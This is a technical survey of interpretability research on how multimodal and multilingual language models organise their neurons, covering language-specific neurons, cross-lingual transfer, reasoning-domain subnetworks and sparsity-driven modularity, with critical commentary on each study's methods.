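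*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) classifies designs that attach separate encoders to a language model as late fusion. In early fusion, a single transformer processes tokens from every modality directly. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared three models that attach a pretrained encoder with three "native" models that learn to process images and text together. They used CKA to measure how far each layer's image representations had moved from their starting point. The native models changed these representations from the early layers on, while the others left them largely intact until later layers.

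Adding noise to the activations gave further evidence of this difference. Noise in the first eight layers lowered accuracy on a general test by 21 to 24 percentage points in the native models and by 9 to 13 points in the models with attached encoders. Noise in the second half of the network did more harm to the models with attached encoders. The native models may therefore avoid some of the delay that back-patching is meant to correct. But the two groups also differ in training data and methods, and Zhu and Wu say that a fully controlled comparison isn't feasible. They also did not compare circuits.

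Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford controlled the training more closely in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They took models trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, then gave each the same further training on text and images. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less its text tokens attended to the image, and the weaker the activity in the MLPs reserved for images. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that such models rely on what they learned from language.

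They also trained 13.5-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens. One received images from the start and another only after 60% of training, with the same total number of image tokens. Starting early helped slightly. The first model scored 41.4% on visual understanding, compared with 40.7% for the second, and was about one point better on language.

In a further experiment with smaller models, the researchers varied which parts text and images shared. A model that shared everything predicted text worse than a text-only model, with perplexity 0.27 higher. Sharing attention but giving each modality its own MLPs lowered perplexity by 0.21, while separating everything made almost no difference. These models were trained on very simple data, in which the images were plain coloured backgrounds. With real photographs and ordinary text, sharing attention but not MLPs raised perplexity by 0.08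 instead of lowering it.

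## Languages and text domains in one language model

A multilingual model receives all its languages as tokens from one vocabulary, whereas pictures and text reach a vision-language model by different routes. Multilingual models usually have no part reserved for any one language. In the training experiments with copies of English, and with English and Chinese, small models shared little between vocabularies. Larger models trained on dozens of real languages share much more, especially in their middle layers, but they also contain neurons that are active mainly for one language or a few related ones.

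### Finding language-specific neurons

Researchers often find these neurons with a score called LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They run text in several languages through the model and record p_k, the fraction of tokens in language k for which a neuron's activation is above zero. They then turn these fractions into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the shares:

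q_k = p_k / Σ_j p_j

LAPE = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the sum of a neuron's activation rates, and high when the languages have equal shares. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens, 5% of German tokens and 5% of Hindi tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.64. A neuron that is active on 30% of tokens in every language has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three languages.

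A neuron active on 0.4%, 0.05% and 0.05% of tokens would also score 0.64, although it is almost never active. Researchers therefore discard neurons that are rarely active in every language. The cut-off is usually the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. Of the rest, they keep the neurons with the lowest scores, typically 1% to 5%. They assign each one to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the cut-off, so a neuron can belong to several languages.

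There is always a lowest-scoring 1%, so this procedure finds "language-specific" neurons in any model. The result also depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that is active for both Welsh and English looks specific to Welsh if English is not in the comparison. Because LAPE measures only how often a neuron is active, researchers have to intervene on the neurons to find out what they do.

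### Family and script

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, most language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28. Studies of older models had also found many in the first few layers.

Related languages shared many of these neurons. Swedish and Danish shared 290, about three quarters of each language's set (a Jaccard overlap of 0.61). If both sets were random samples from the lowest-scoring 1% of the model's neurons, they would share about 32. Languages with non-Latin scripts had larger sets and shared few neurons with Latin-script languages. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, compared with about 380 for Swedish.

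Language family and script are hard to separate here because Swedish and Danish share both. Script probably matters a good deal, since the neurons are concentrated in the layers where the model determines its output tokens.

### Changing the output language

To test what the neurons do, Gurgurov and colleagues asked the models six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each of the 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the language of the question and added the usual activation of another language's neurons. For example, when asked in German how it was, Llama 3.1 replied in Japanese that it was well. When they used the lowest-scoring 5% of neurons, the answer was in the intended language 55% of the time, compared with 43% when they only activated the new language's neurons. The method worked best for languages that are common in training data.

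Researchers switched off the neurons for several widely used languages, one after another, while a model answered English questions. Each time, the model began answering in the next most likely language. These neurons therefore help determine which language the model writes in, but much of its ability to understand and answer a question seems to depend on other parts of the model.

Amplifying language-specific neurons produces a similar pattern. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, studied 18 languages in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the three smaller models, setting a language's neurons to high values made an answer in that language more likely relative to the same answer in the original language in over 90% of cases. This test is easier to pass than one that requires the model to switch languages,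 because any shift in the probabilities towards the target language counts.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. When Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified the neurons for the language of the test, average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, by an average of up to 7.2 points. A few languages gained up to 10%, but in general, stronger language-specific activity does not give the model much more knowledge or reasoning ability.

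### Shared neurons and transfer

Mondal and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language-specific neurons do not help a model transfer skills between languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues asked whether neurons shared between languages do, in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025). They chose each language's most frequently active neurons instead of using LAPE, which by design leaves out neurons that are active for many languages. The two papers therefore studied largely different neurons, and their conclusions may both be right.

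Xu and colleagues used the overlap to choose a "bridge" language for the prompt. To translate a word from Arabic to Hebrew, for instance, the model might go through English. They chose the candidate whose neurons depended most closely on the neurons that the source and target languages share. Across 15 language pairs, adding a bridge improved word translation by an average of 6.0% and reading comprehension by 5.3%, compared with prompts without one.

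Much of this gain could come from having a bridge language at all. Simply naming English as the bridge raised Llama 3's accuracy on Arabic to Hebrew from 47.0% to 64.5%, and the neuron method also selected English for 9 of the 15 pairs in Llama. The experiment shows that neuron overlap can help select a prompt, but not that the shared neurons cause transfer.

Researchers also disagree about whether overlap follows language families. Xu and colleagues found that it did within families but not consistently between them. Wang and colleagues had reported in 2024 that even similar languages may not share many neurons in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. These studies define a language's neurons differently, so their overlaps are hard to compare.

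### Into a shared space and out again

In a common account, a multilingual model works in three stages. The first layers convert the input language's words into a representation of their meaning, the middle layers process that meaning in a form that many languages share, and the last layers convert the result into words of the output language. The semantic hub hypothesis likewise proposes a space shared across languages and modalities.

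Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the neurons that move activations from one stage to the next. They gave Llama 3 8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The activations for each language started in separate clusters, came together towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

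Tezuka and Inoue scored each MLP neuron by how much its output αv (its fixed vector v times its activation α) brings the residual stream closer to a target point C:

score = average of [sim(h + αv, C) − sim(h, C)]

Here, h is the stream just before the MLP and sim is cosine similarity. In layers 1 to 20, C is the average activation for sentences in the language and their English translations, which represents the shared space. In layers 21 to 32, it is the average for the language alone. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in each group, about 0.2% of the model's neurons, are the "transfer neurons". The table gives the Jaccard overlap between languages:

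| Languages | Neurons leading into the shared space | Neurons leading out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Italian | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Japanese and Korean | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Japanese and Italian | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Japanese and Dutch | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Random sets of this size would score below 0.05. The neurons that lead in overlap more than those that lead out, perhaps because they all move activations towards the same place, while those that lead out have a different destination for each language. The method explains some of this difference, since English makes up half of every target in the early layers. The activity of the neurons that lead out was also more closely tied to a particular language, so they probably include many of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies.

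When Tezuka and Inoue switched off the neurons leading in, pairs of translated sentences became harder to distinguish from pairs of unrelated sentences. The model also got worse at factual questions it had previously answered well. Its score, based on word overlap with the correct answer, had been about 0.65 in each language. It fell by 0.49 for Italian, 0.41 for Dutch, 0.15 for Japanese and 0.06 for Korean. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04.

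The losses were smallest for Japanese and Korean, although these languages start furthest from English and so should depend most on neurons that move them towards it. The neurons may also have other functions that matter more for Dutch and Italian. The experiment is strong evidence that the model depends on these neurons, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis about why.

### How concept neurons become shared

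Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, used saved checkpoints from BLOOM's training to track how a shared space across languages formed. They collected English sentences with and without each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and machine-translated them into other languages. For each concept and language, they found the 500 MLP neurons whose activations best predicted whether the concept was present.

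In BLOOM-560M, languages shared more neurons as training progressed, until an average pair had about a sixth of their 500 neurons in common. Two random sets of 500 would share about 0.5%. The overlap was mainly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Languages with the same script tended to be more alike, but so were Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but use different scripts.

Over the same period, the language the model was reading became harder to identify from its activations. After 1,000 training steps, a linear probe could identify the language accurately at every layer. After 400,000 steps, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and also dropped in the middle layers, but remained high in the last layers.

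Riemenschneider and Frank then set the "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text to their typical values for that concept and let the model generate text. The model wrote about earthquakes mostly in Spanish at training step 10,000, but mostly in English at step 400,000. The neurons had apparently come to represent the concept more than the language. Setting the neurons found with Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili, so the shared concepts seem to be linked most strongly to the languages with the most training data.

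Like Schäfer and colleagues, they attribute the sharing to limited capacity. But BLOOM-7B1 showed the same trends with more than ten times as many parameters, so limited capacity may not be the only cause. The tokens that real languages have in common may also contribute to the sharing.

### Removing shared and language-specific weights

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shared from language-specific processing by ablating individual weights. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on English, Chinese and French, and estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient. Some weights were important for all three languages (the "core") and others mainly for one. The researchers then set the top 1% of each group to zero.

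The researchers removed weights from the model and measured how well its activations still predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Removing one language's weights had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. Removing English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers.

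The core result is difficult to interpret because the ablation destroyed the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas guessing at random from the model's vocabulary would give about 152,000. Ablating any weights that the model can't run without would cause a similar collapse, whether or not those weights process meaning in a form common to all languages. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest ablating different amounts and comparing ablations that do equal harm to the model's predictions. The language-specific result is more informative because those ablations left the model largely working and the damage depended on the language.

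### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

If the middle layers hold facts in a form common to all languages, a model that learns a fact in German should be able to recall it in Japanese. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 384 questions, each translated into 12 languages and based on a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of them. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

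The test has two scores. The overall score is the share of all question versions that the model answers correctly both in that language and in the source language. The transfer score counts only the facts that the model knows in the source language:

transfer = (correct in both languages) / (correct in the source language)

| Model | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
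| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Even the best of the eight models therefore failed to transfer about a third of the facts it knew. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do considerably better.

Script again made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, but it was high among languages with the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the others. Larger models did not always transfer more. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger scored only about 7 percentage points higher. The overall score kept rising, mainly because larger models had learned more facts in the source language.

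Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score was 62% without a hint, 70% when the prompt named the source language, 76% when the prompt gave the article's title, and 96% when the model could read the source passage. The model could therefore nearly always understand the question and write the answer in the new language, and most failures came from not recalling the fact. The improvement from naming the source language suggests that access to a fact depends partly on the language in which the model learned it.

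Goldman and colleagues assume that a fact without an article in a language is also rare in that language's training data. If the training data did include some of these facts in that language, the scores would overstate transfer. The results are consistent with BLOOM's shared neurons if concepts that appear often in every language, such as "earthquake", become shared more readily than rare facts.

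### Comparing a general model with specialised ones

Neuron studies usually examine one general model at a time. Zhao's (2025) Edinburgh thesis, *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations*, compares a general model with specialised ones. Its method, MOSSA (Model-Oriented Sub-population and Spectral Analysis), uses one model trained on a mixture of data and a separate model trained on each kind of data in the mixture. Zhao gives the general model and a specialised model the same new text and compares their activations layer by layer. High similarity would suggest that the general model has a specialised section for that kind of text.

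In the first study, the kinds of data were Amazon reviews of books, clothing, electronics, home goods and films. Zhao trained versions of BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words, on 10,000 reviews of each kind. The similarity measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of activations to its main directions, finds the combinations of them that correlate best between the models, and averages the correlations. These are the final-layer results for the general model and the books model:

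| Model size relative to BERT-base | Similarity for general words | Similarity for book-related words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Book-related words, such as "autobiographical", are those that appear in at least 20 book reviews and at most 10 reviews of other kinds. From the 25% model upwards, the larger the general model, the more similar its representations of these words were to the specialised model's. For general words, similarity was lowest in the largest model. Articles from a how-to website produced the same pattern. Zhao concludes that a general model with enough capacity keeps something close to a copy of the specialised model's behaviour.

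A simpler explanation is that both models started from the same random weights and learned the book-related words from almost the same sentences, since the general model's training set included all the books model's reviews. By contrast, the general model also saw words such as "totally" in four other kinds of review. SVCCA, like CKA, can give inflated scores when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, which is most likely for rare words in wide models. It also can't show whether the general model processes book reviews with separate neurons.

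Zhao's second study compared one model trained on 33 languages with 33 single-language models. Each language had the same amount of Wikipedia text, about 30 million tokens. For language ℓ, Zhao calculated a matrix Ω_ℓ of covariances between the two models' activations, and factored all 33 matrices together:

Ω_ℓ ≈ U_ℓ Σ_ℓ Vᵀ

V is the same for every language, so the diagonal entries of Σ_ℓ measure how strongly each language uses the same directions. The average of these entries differed least between languages around layer 6 of 12, which is consistent with the three-stage account. Grouping languages by their full sets of entries largely recovered the Germanic, Romance and Slavic families.

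Chinese and Japanese had lower averages than the other languages. When Zhao rewrote both in the Latin alphabet and retrained the models, the two languages moved closer to the rest in every layer above the embeddings. This is better evidence for the effect of script than a comparison of different languages, because the language stays the same. But romanisation also removes distinctions between words that sound alike.

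Zhao also cut the training text for individual languages to a tenth. The averages for English and French, which had close relatives in the mixture, hardly changed. The averages for Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, which had no close relatives there, fell from about 0.3 to nearly 0. A language with little data therefore seems to benefit from joint training mainly when the model also learns a related language.

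### Training one language's neurons

Fine-tuning language-specific neurons may also improve a general model in one language without making it worse elsewhere. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) used LAPE to choose neurons for 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. They then fine-tuned only the weights attached to those neurons, on up to 100 million tokens of text. For Welsh in Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 6,020 neurons and fine-tuned 74 million weights, or 0.92% of the model.

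The table shows Llama's average scores across the 12 languages. The language score combines translation, reading comprehension and topic classification, and the general score covers knowledge and common sense. LoRA trains small added matrices, and IA³ trains only factors that rescale activations.

| What is trained | Share of weights | Language score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 29.6 | 63.1 |
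| Whole model | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language-specific neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Training the language-specific neurons raised the language score by 3.5 points with almost no loss of general ability. The benefit varied by language and model. In Llama, Maltese gained more than 8 points but Georgian lost 1.1. In Aya Expanse 8B, Maltese gained 21.5 points.

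Training the whole model made it much worse even in the target languages, which suggests that those training settings were poor, so training random neurons is a more useful comparison. On translation, this did almost as well as training the language-specific neurons, scoring 30.95 against 31.37 on one test from the target language into English. It did much worse on reading comprehension, scoring 59.8% against 66.8%, while the original model had scored 66.5%. The main advantage of training the language-specific neurons was therefore that it did less damage to the model's existing abilities.

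The position of the language-specific neurons may explain part of their advantage over the random ones. Gurgurov and colleagues spread the random neurons evenly across the layers, while most of the language-specific neurons were in the upper layers, after the layers where languages share most. Training random neurons from those upper layers would show how much the choice of individual neurons matters.

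## Language and three kinds of reasoning in large models

The language-specific neurons in multilingual models mostly affect which language the model writes in. Different kinds of reasoning might also have their own neurons, even within one language. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The most important neurons for each task overlapped more than four times as much between tasks from the same domain as between tasks from different domains.

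### Finding the neurons for each task

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ in one detail and have different answers:

| Domain | Number of tasks | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) | "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = (3) | 130 − 129 = (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck dropped in a bath (floats) | An iron chain dropped in a pool (sinks) |
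| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost the competition (sad) |

The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Han and colleagues kept only pairs where a model got both versions right, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. A neuron that only detects the text's topic, such as water, and responds equally in both versions scores zero. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

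### Overlap and ablation

The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains share about 6%. Random sets of this size would share only 0.1%. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more top neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks from the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Overlap was higher within domains than between them in all six models.

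Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did another task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the altered version of the question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The domains differed considerably:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
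|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Of the four abilities, language is the most separate. In one example, ablating a larger set of language neurons made a model's answer about rubber bands ungrammatical but left the physics correct, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact. The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the effects of the two kinds of ablation was not statistically significant.

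The size of these losses depends heavily on the method. Inserting an activation from the altered question removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried mean ablation in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. The loss within a domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Damage within each domain still exceeded damage across domains, but the model apparently keeps most of its performance without these neurons, perhaps because other parts compensate.

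The separation also weakens as the sets get larger. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The domains therefore seem to differ in their most important neurons and share many of the others, which is closer to shared parts with branches than to disjoint subnetworks.

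Finally, Han and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the tasks by neuron overlap, without giving it the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Han and colleagues set the number of groups to four in advance, so the result supports how they grouped the tasks more than their choice of four domains.

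### Shared vocabulary within a domain

The main objection is that tasks in one domain use similar words. Social questions mention people and feelings, and physical questions mention objects and materials. The neurons might respond to these topics and have little to do with the reasoning.

Han and colleagues first reply that the full pattern doesn't appear in GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters that handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words, yet its neurons showed only the division between language and everything else. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the difference between overlap within domains and overlap across domains was small and barely significant.

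This evidence is weaker than it seems. GPT-2 got both versions right in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually chose the same answer for both. Attribution patching identifies neurons that cause the answer to change between versions, so it can find little when the answer stays the same, whether or not vocabulary matters in models that can do the tasks. GPT-2's overlaps are also noisy because the top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37 neurons.

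The second reply is a direct comparison with the wording of the prompts. The researchers measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways and ran the same clustering on each measure. The best match to the four domains came from SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and it scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. They also fitted the equation

overlap = β × (1 if the tasks share a domain, otherwise 0) + γ × (similarity of the prompts) + constant

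with overlap measured in standard deviations. If wording explained everything, β would be zero. It was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT. All four values were statistically significant. Overlap therefore depends on something besides the meaning of the prompts, but the domain effect that remains is much smaller after the best of the four controls.

These controls cover the prompts but not the answers, even though attribution patching measures effects on the answers. Most of the physical tasks and a third of the social tasks also share a template with two solved examples. Task format can matter a great deal. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions with prompts for longer answers in the same subject area or language. The two formats shared 35% of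 their most important neurons, whereas two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A stronger test would use the same formats and answer words in all four domains.

### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues chose their four domains because each corresponds to a network in the human brain. There is good evidence that language and reasoning are separate in the brain. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) describes research by Hope Kean and Evelina Fedorenko showing that people with severely impaired language can still do well on tasks that require logic. According to *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, language and reasoning about other minds activate areas of the prefrontal cortex that are next to, but distinct from, the areas for cognitive control. These boundaries are sharp in individuals but blurred in group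 averages.

Physical reasoning is less clearly separate. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* reports that brain regions that respond to moving objects also respond more when people remember many locations instead of a few. In the language models, too, the physical tasks overlapped most with other domains.

The parallel seems weakest for formal reasoning. In the brain, formal reasoning draws on the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports an experiment with 52 people in which the multiple demand network responded to both sentences and lists of nonsense words whenever participants had a task to do. The formal-reasoning neurons in the language models don't appear to have such a general role, since ablating them lowered accuracy in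 other domains by only 3 points.

Brain networks occupy particular patches of tissue, but the models' neurons for all four domains are mixed in the middle and late layers, with additional language neurons in the early ones. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* concludes that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and that their more distributed organisation partly resembles that of bird and small mammal brains. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

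Han and colleagues also conclude from the comparison that saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation. Specialisation might save energy in a brain, because fewer neurons have to be active at once, but a language model's training doesn't penalise active neurons. They suggest that separate neurons prevent different computations from disrupting each other, both when the model is running and when training changes its weights (gradient conflict), but they did not test this explanation.

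### From kinds of task to kinds of data

The four domains are kinds of task, not separate training datasets. A single detective novel can require grammar, deduction, physical reasoning and guesses about motives. Finding different neurons for physical and social reasoning therefore doesn't show that different training datasets produce separate subnetworks.

The model might separate tasks because each kind of reasoning is concentrated in different training texts, such as code in software repositories and social reasoning in fiction. Or it might separate them because they need different computations, in which case two datasets that need the same computation should share neurons.

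Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, favour the first explanation. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As in LAPE, they calculated how each neuron's activity was divided among the different kinds of text, but they measured how strongly the neuron was active instead of how often.

They first compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for one of these. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for one kind of text raised the loss on that text by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than zeroing random neurons did. The loss on the other three barely changed.

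Armstrong and colleagues then compared questions from four groups of academic subjects, all in English. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60%, although a linear probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. The researchers conclude that separate neurons form only when the training data uses largely separate sets of tokens. This fits the experiments with copied vocabularies, but the team inferred it from existing models rather than training new ones to test it.

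Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding of separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, since both sets of questions are in English. This may be because Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how active they are, whereas Han and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer. A neuron that is active in all English text but affects the answer only in physical questions would count as specialised only under the second method. Another possible explanation is that the academic questions need much the same kind of reasoning whatever their subject.

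The subjects even show signs of weak separation. Zeroing the neurons most selective for one subject group lowered accuracy on that group by an average of 12 to 18 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on the other groups.

One result favours shared computation. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons. Zeroing the English neurons had a smaller effect in two of the models and none in the third. Mathematics and code therefore seem to use some of the same neurons, although they look very different as text. This also supports putting both in the formal domain.

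### Overlap before any training

Finished models can't show how these divisions form. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, from random weights and repeated the attribution analysis at every training step. They used 14 tasks in the style of Han and colleagues and selected the top 983 neurons (1% of the total) for each. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the fraction of those 983 neurons that both share.

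Before the first training step, two of the tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons, about 3.6 times the 4.2% baseline Li and Li use for comparison. They conclude that the map of tasks is "pre-carved".

The figure comes from a single pair of nearly identical tasks. In both, the model must choose a singular or plural noun after a word such as "that" or "those". One task uses regular nouns ("boy" or "boys") and the other irregular ones ("axis" or "axes"). The baseline is the average overlap of these two tasks with a third that puts an adjective before the noun, as in "these bad dishes".

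A network with random weights has not learned any grammar, so this overlap must come from the inputs and the method. In the first two tasks, only the last word of the prompt changes between versions. The overlap probably arises because the method compares much the same pair of words at the same position in both tasks, and the same neurons respond to the change. In the third task, the last word is an adjective that stays the same. Attention and the MLP run side by side in each of Pythia's layers, so neurons in the first layer receive only the current token, and their activations at that position can't differ between the two versions.

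The measurements fit this account. The first two tasks had about 40% of their top neurons in the first layer, while every first-layer neuron scored exactly zero on the third task. Li and Li leave the cause open, partly because replacing the adjective with a random word did not remove the first layer's contribution. That result would also fit this account if the random words differed between the two versions of a prompt.

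Some of the overlap in large models could have the same origin. The 46 tasks include the same three grammar tasks, and arithmetic problems that appear in both digits and words. GPT-2 is not a sufficient control for this effect because its neurons showed clear structure only for language. Repeating the analysis on untrained versions of the six models would show how much overlap exists without learning. The ablation results are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure effects on abilities the models acquired in training.

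### Two jumps in the first hundred steps

During training, the overlap between the two grammar tasks stayed at about 15% for 17 steps, then rose by 6.7 percentage points in a single step. It then fluctuated between 24% and 44% until step 79, when it jumped by another 15.4 points, and later reached 53% to 61%. A second training run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. The learning rate rose throughout, but the size of the jumps did not follow it closely. Li and Li don't know what triggered them.

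The set of shared neurons kept changing even while the overlap was high. Over the first 85 steps, 2,303 different neurons belonged to it at some point, and only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80.

The physical tasks developed no lasting structure. Their overlap with one another stayed close to their overlap with other domains, and the model's loss on them barely fell. Li and Li suggest that overlap rises above the baseline only in domains the model is learning. This is consistent with the lack of separate kinds of reasoning in GPT-2.

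They also argue that avoiding interference can't have caused the divisions, because the divisions exist before learning starts. But early overlap between two versions of one grammar task does little to explain why language, physical and social reasoning later use different neurons. Interference could still cause that separation during training.

These results are hard to extend to large models. Step 80 comes after about 168 million tokens, less than 0.1% of a full Pythia training run, and the study covers two runs of one small model. Models also change a lot later in training. Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints from three families of mixture-of-experts models and found that the ranking of neurons by importance kept shifting throughout pretraining, then hardly changed during fine-tuning. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that the reuse of the same parts within a task was highest during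 the first 32 billion tokens, and that most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion. The first hundred steps may show how an overlap begins, but they can't show which divisions will last.

### Sparsity as a cause of separation

A direct way to study what causes a network's organisation is to change the training and see whether the organisation changes. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five rules at once and varied a sparsity penalty, which encourages a network to use few connections.

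The networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. They received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a separate set of outputs for each rule. Training minimised

average error on the rules + l × (average of |w|^γ in each weight matrix, added over the matrices)

where w is a weight and l sets the strength of the penalty. When γ = 1, the penalty pulls small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, so many weights end up at or near zero. When γ = 2, the pull weakens as a weight shrinks, and more small weights survive.

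To find the subnetwork for a rule, the researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much the rule's output changed. They kept up to a quarter of the weights in each matrix, choosing those with the largest effects. They also calculated how far each selected weight's importance was concentrated on one rule:

concentration = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

where p_r is the share of the weight's importance that belongs to rule r. The result is 0 if a weight matters equally for all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 1 if it matters for only one.

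Without a penalty, the importance-weighted average concentration in the third layer was 0.28. With γ = 1, it was 0.48 at l = 1 and 0.88 at l = 5. The first layer remained largely shared. At l = 5, each rule's subnetwork was much smaller and kept nearly all of the full network's accuracy on that rule. With γ = 2, the subnetworks were larger, less accurate and less specialised. This is good evidence that sparsity causes separation in these networks, since only the penalty changed and each setting had 30 independent runs.

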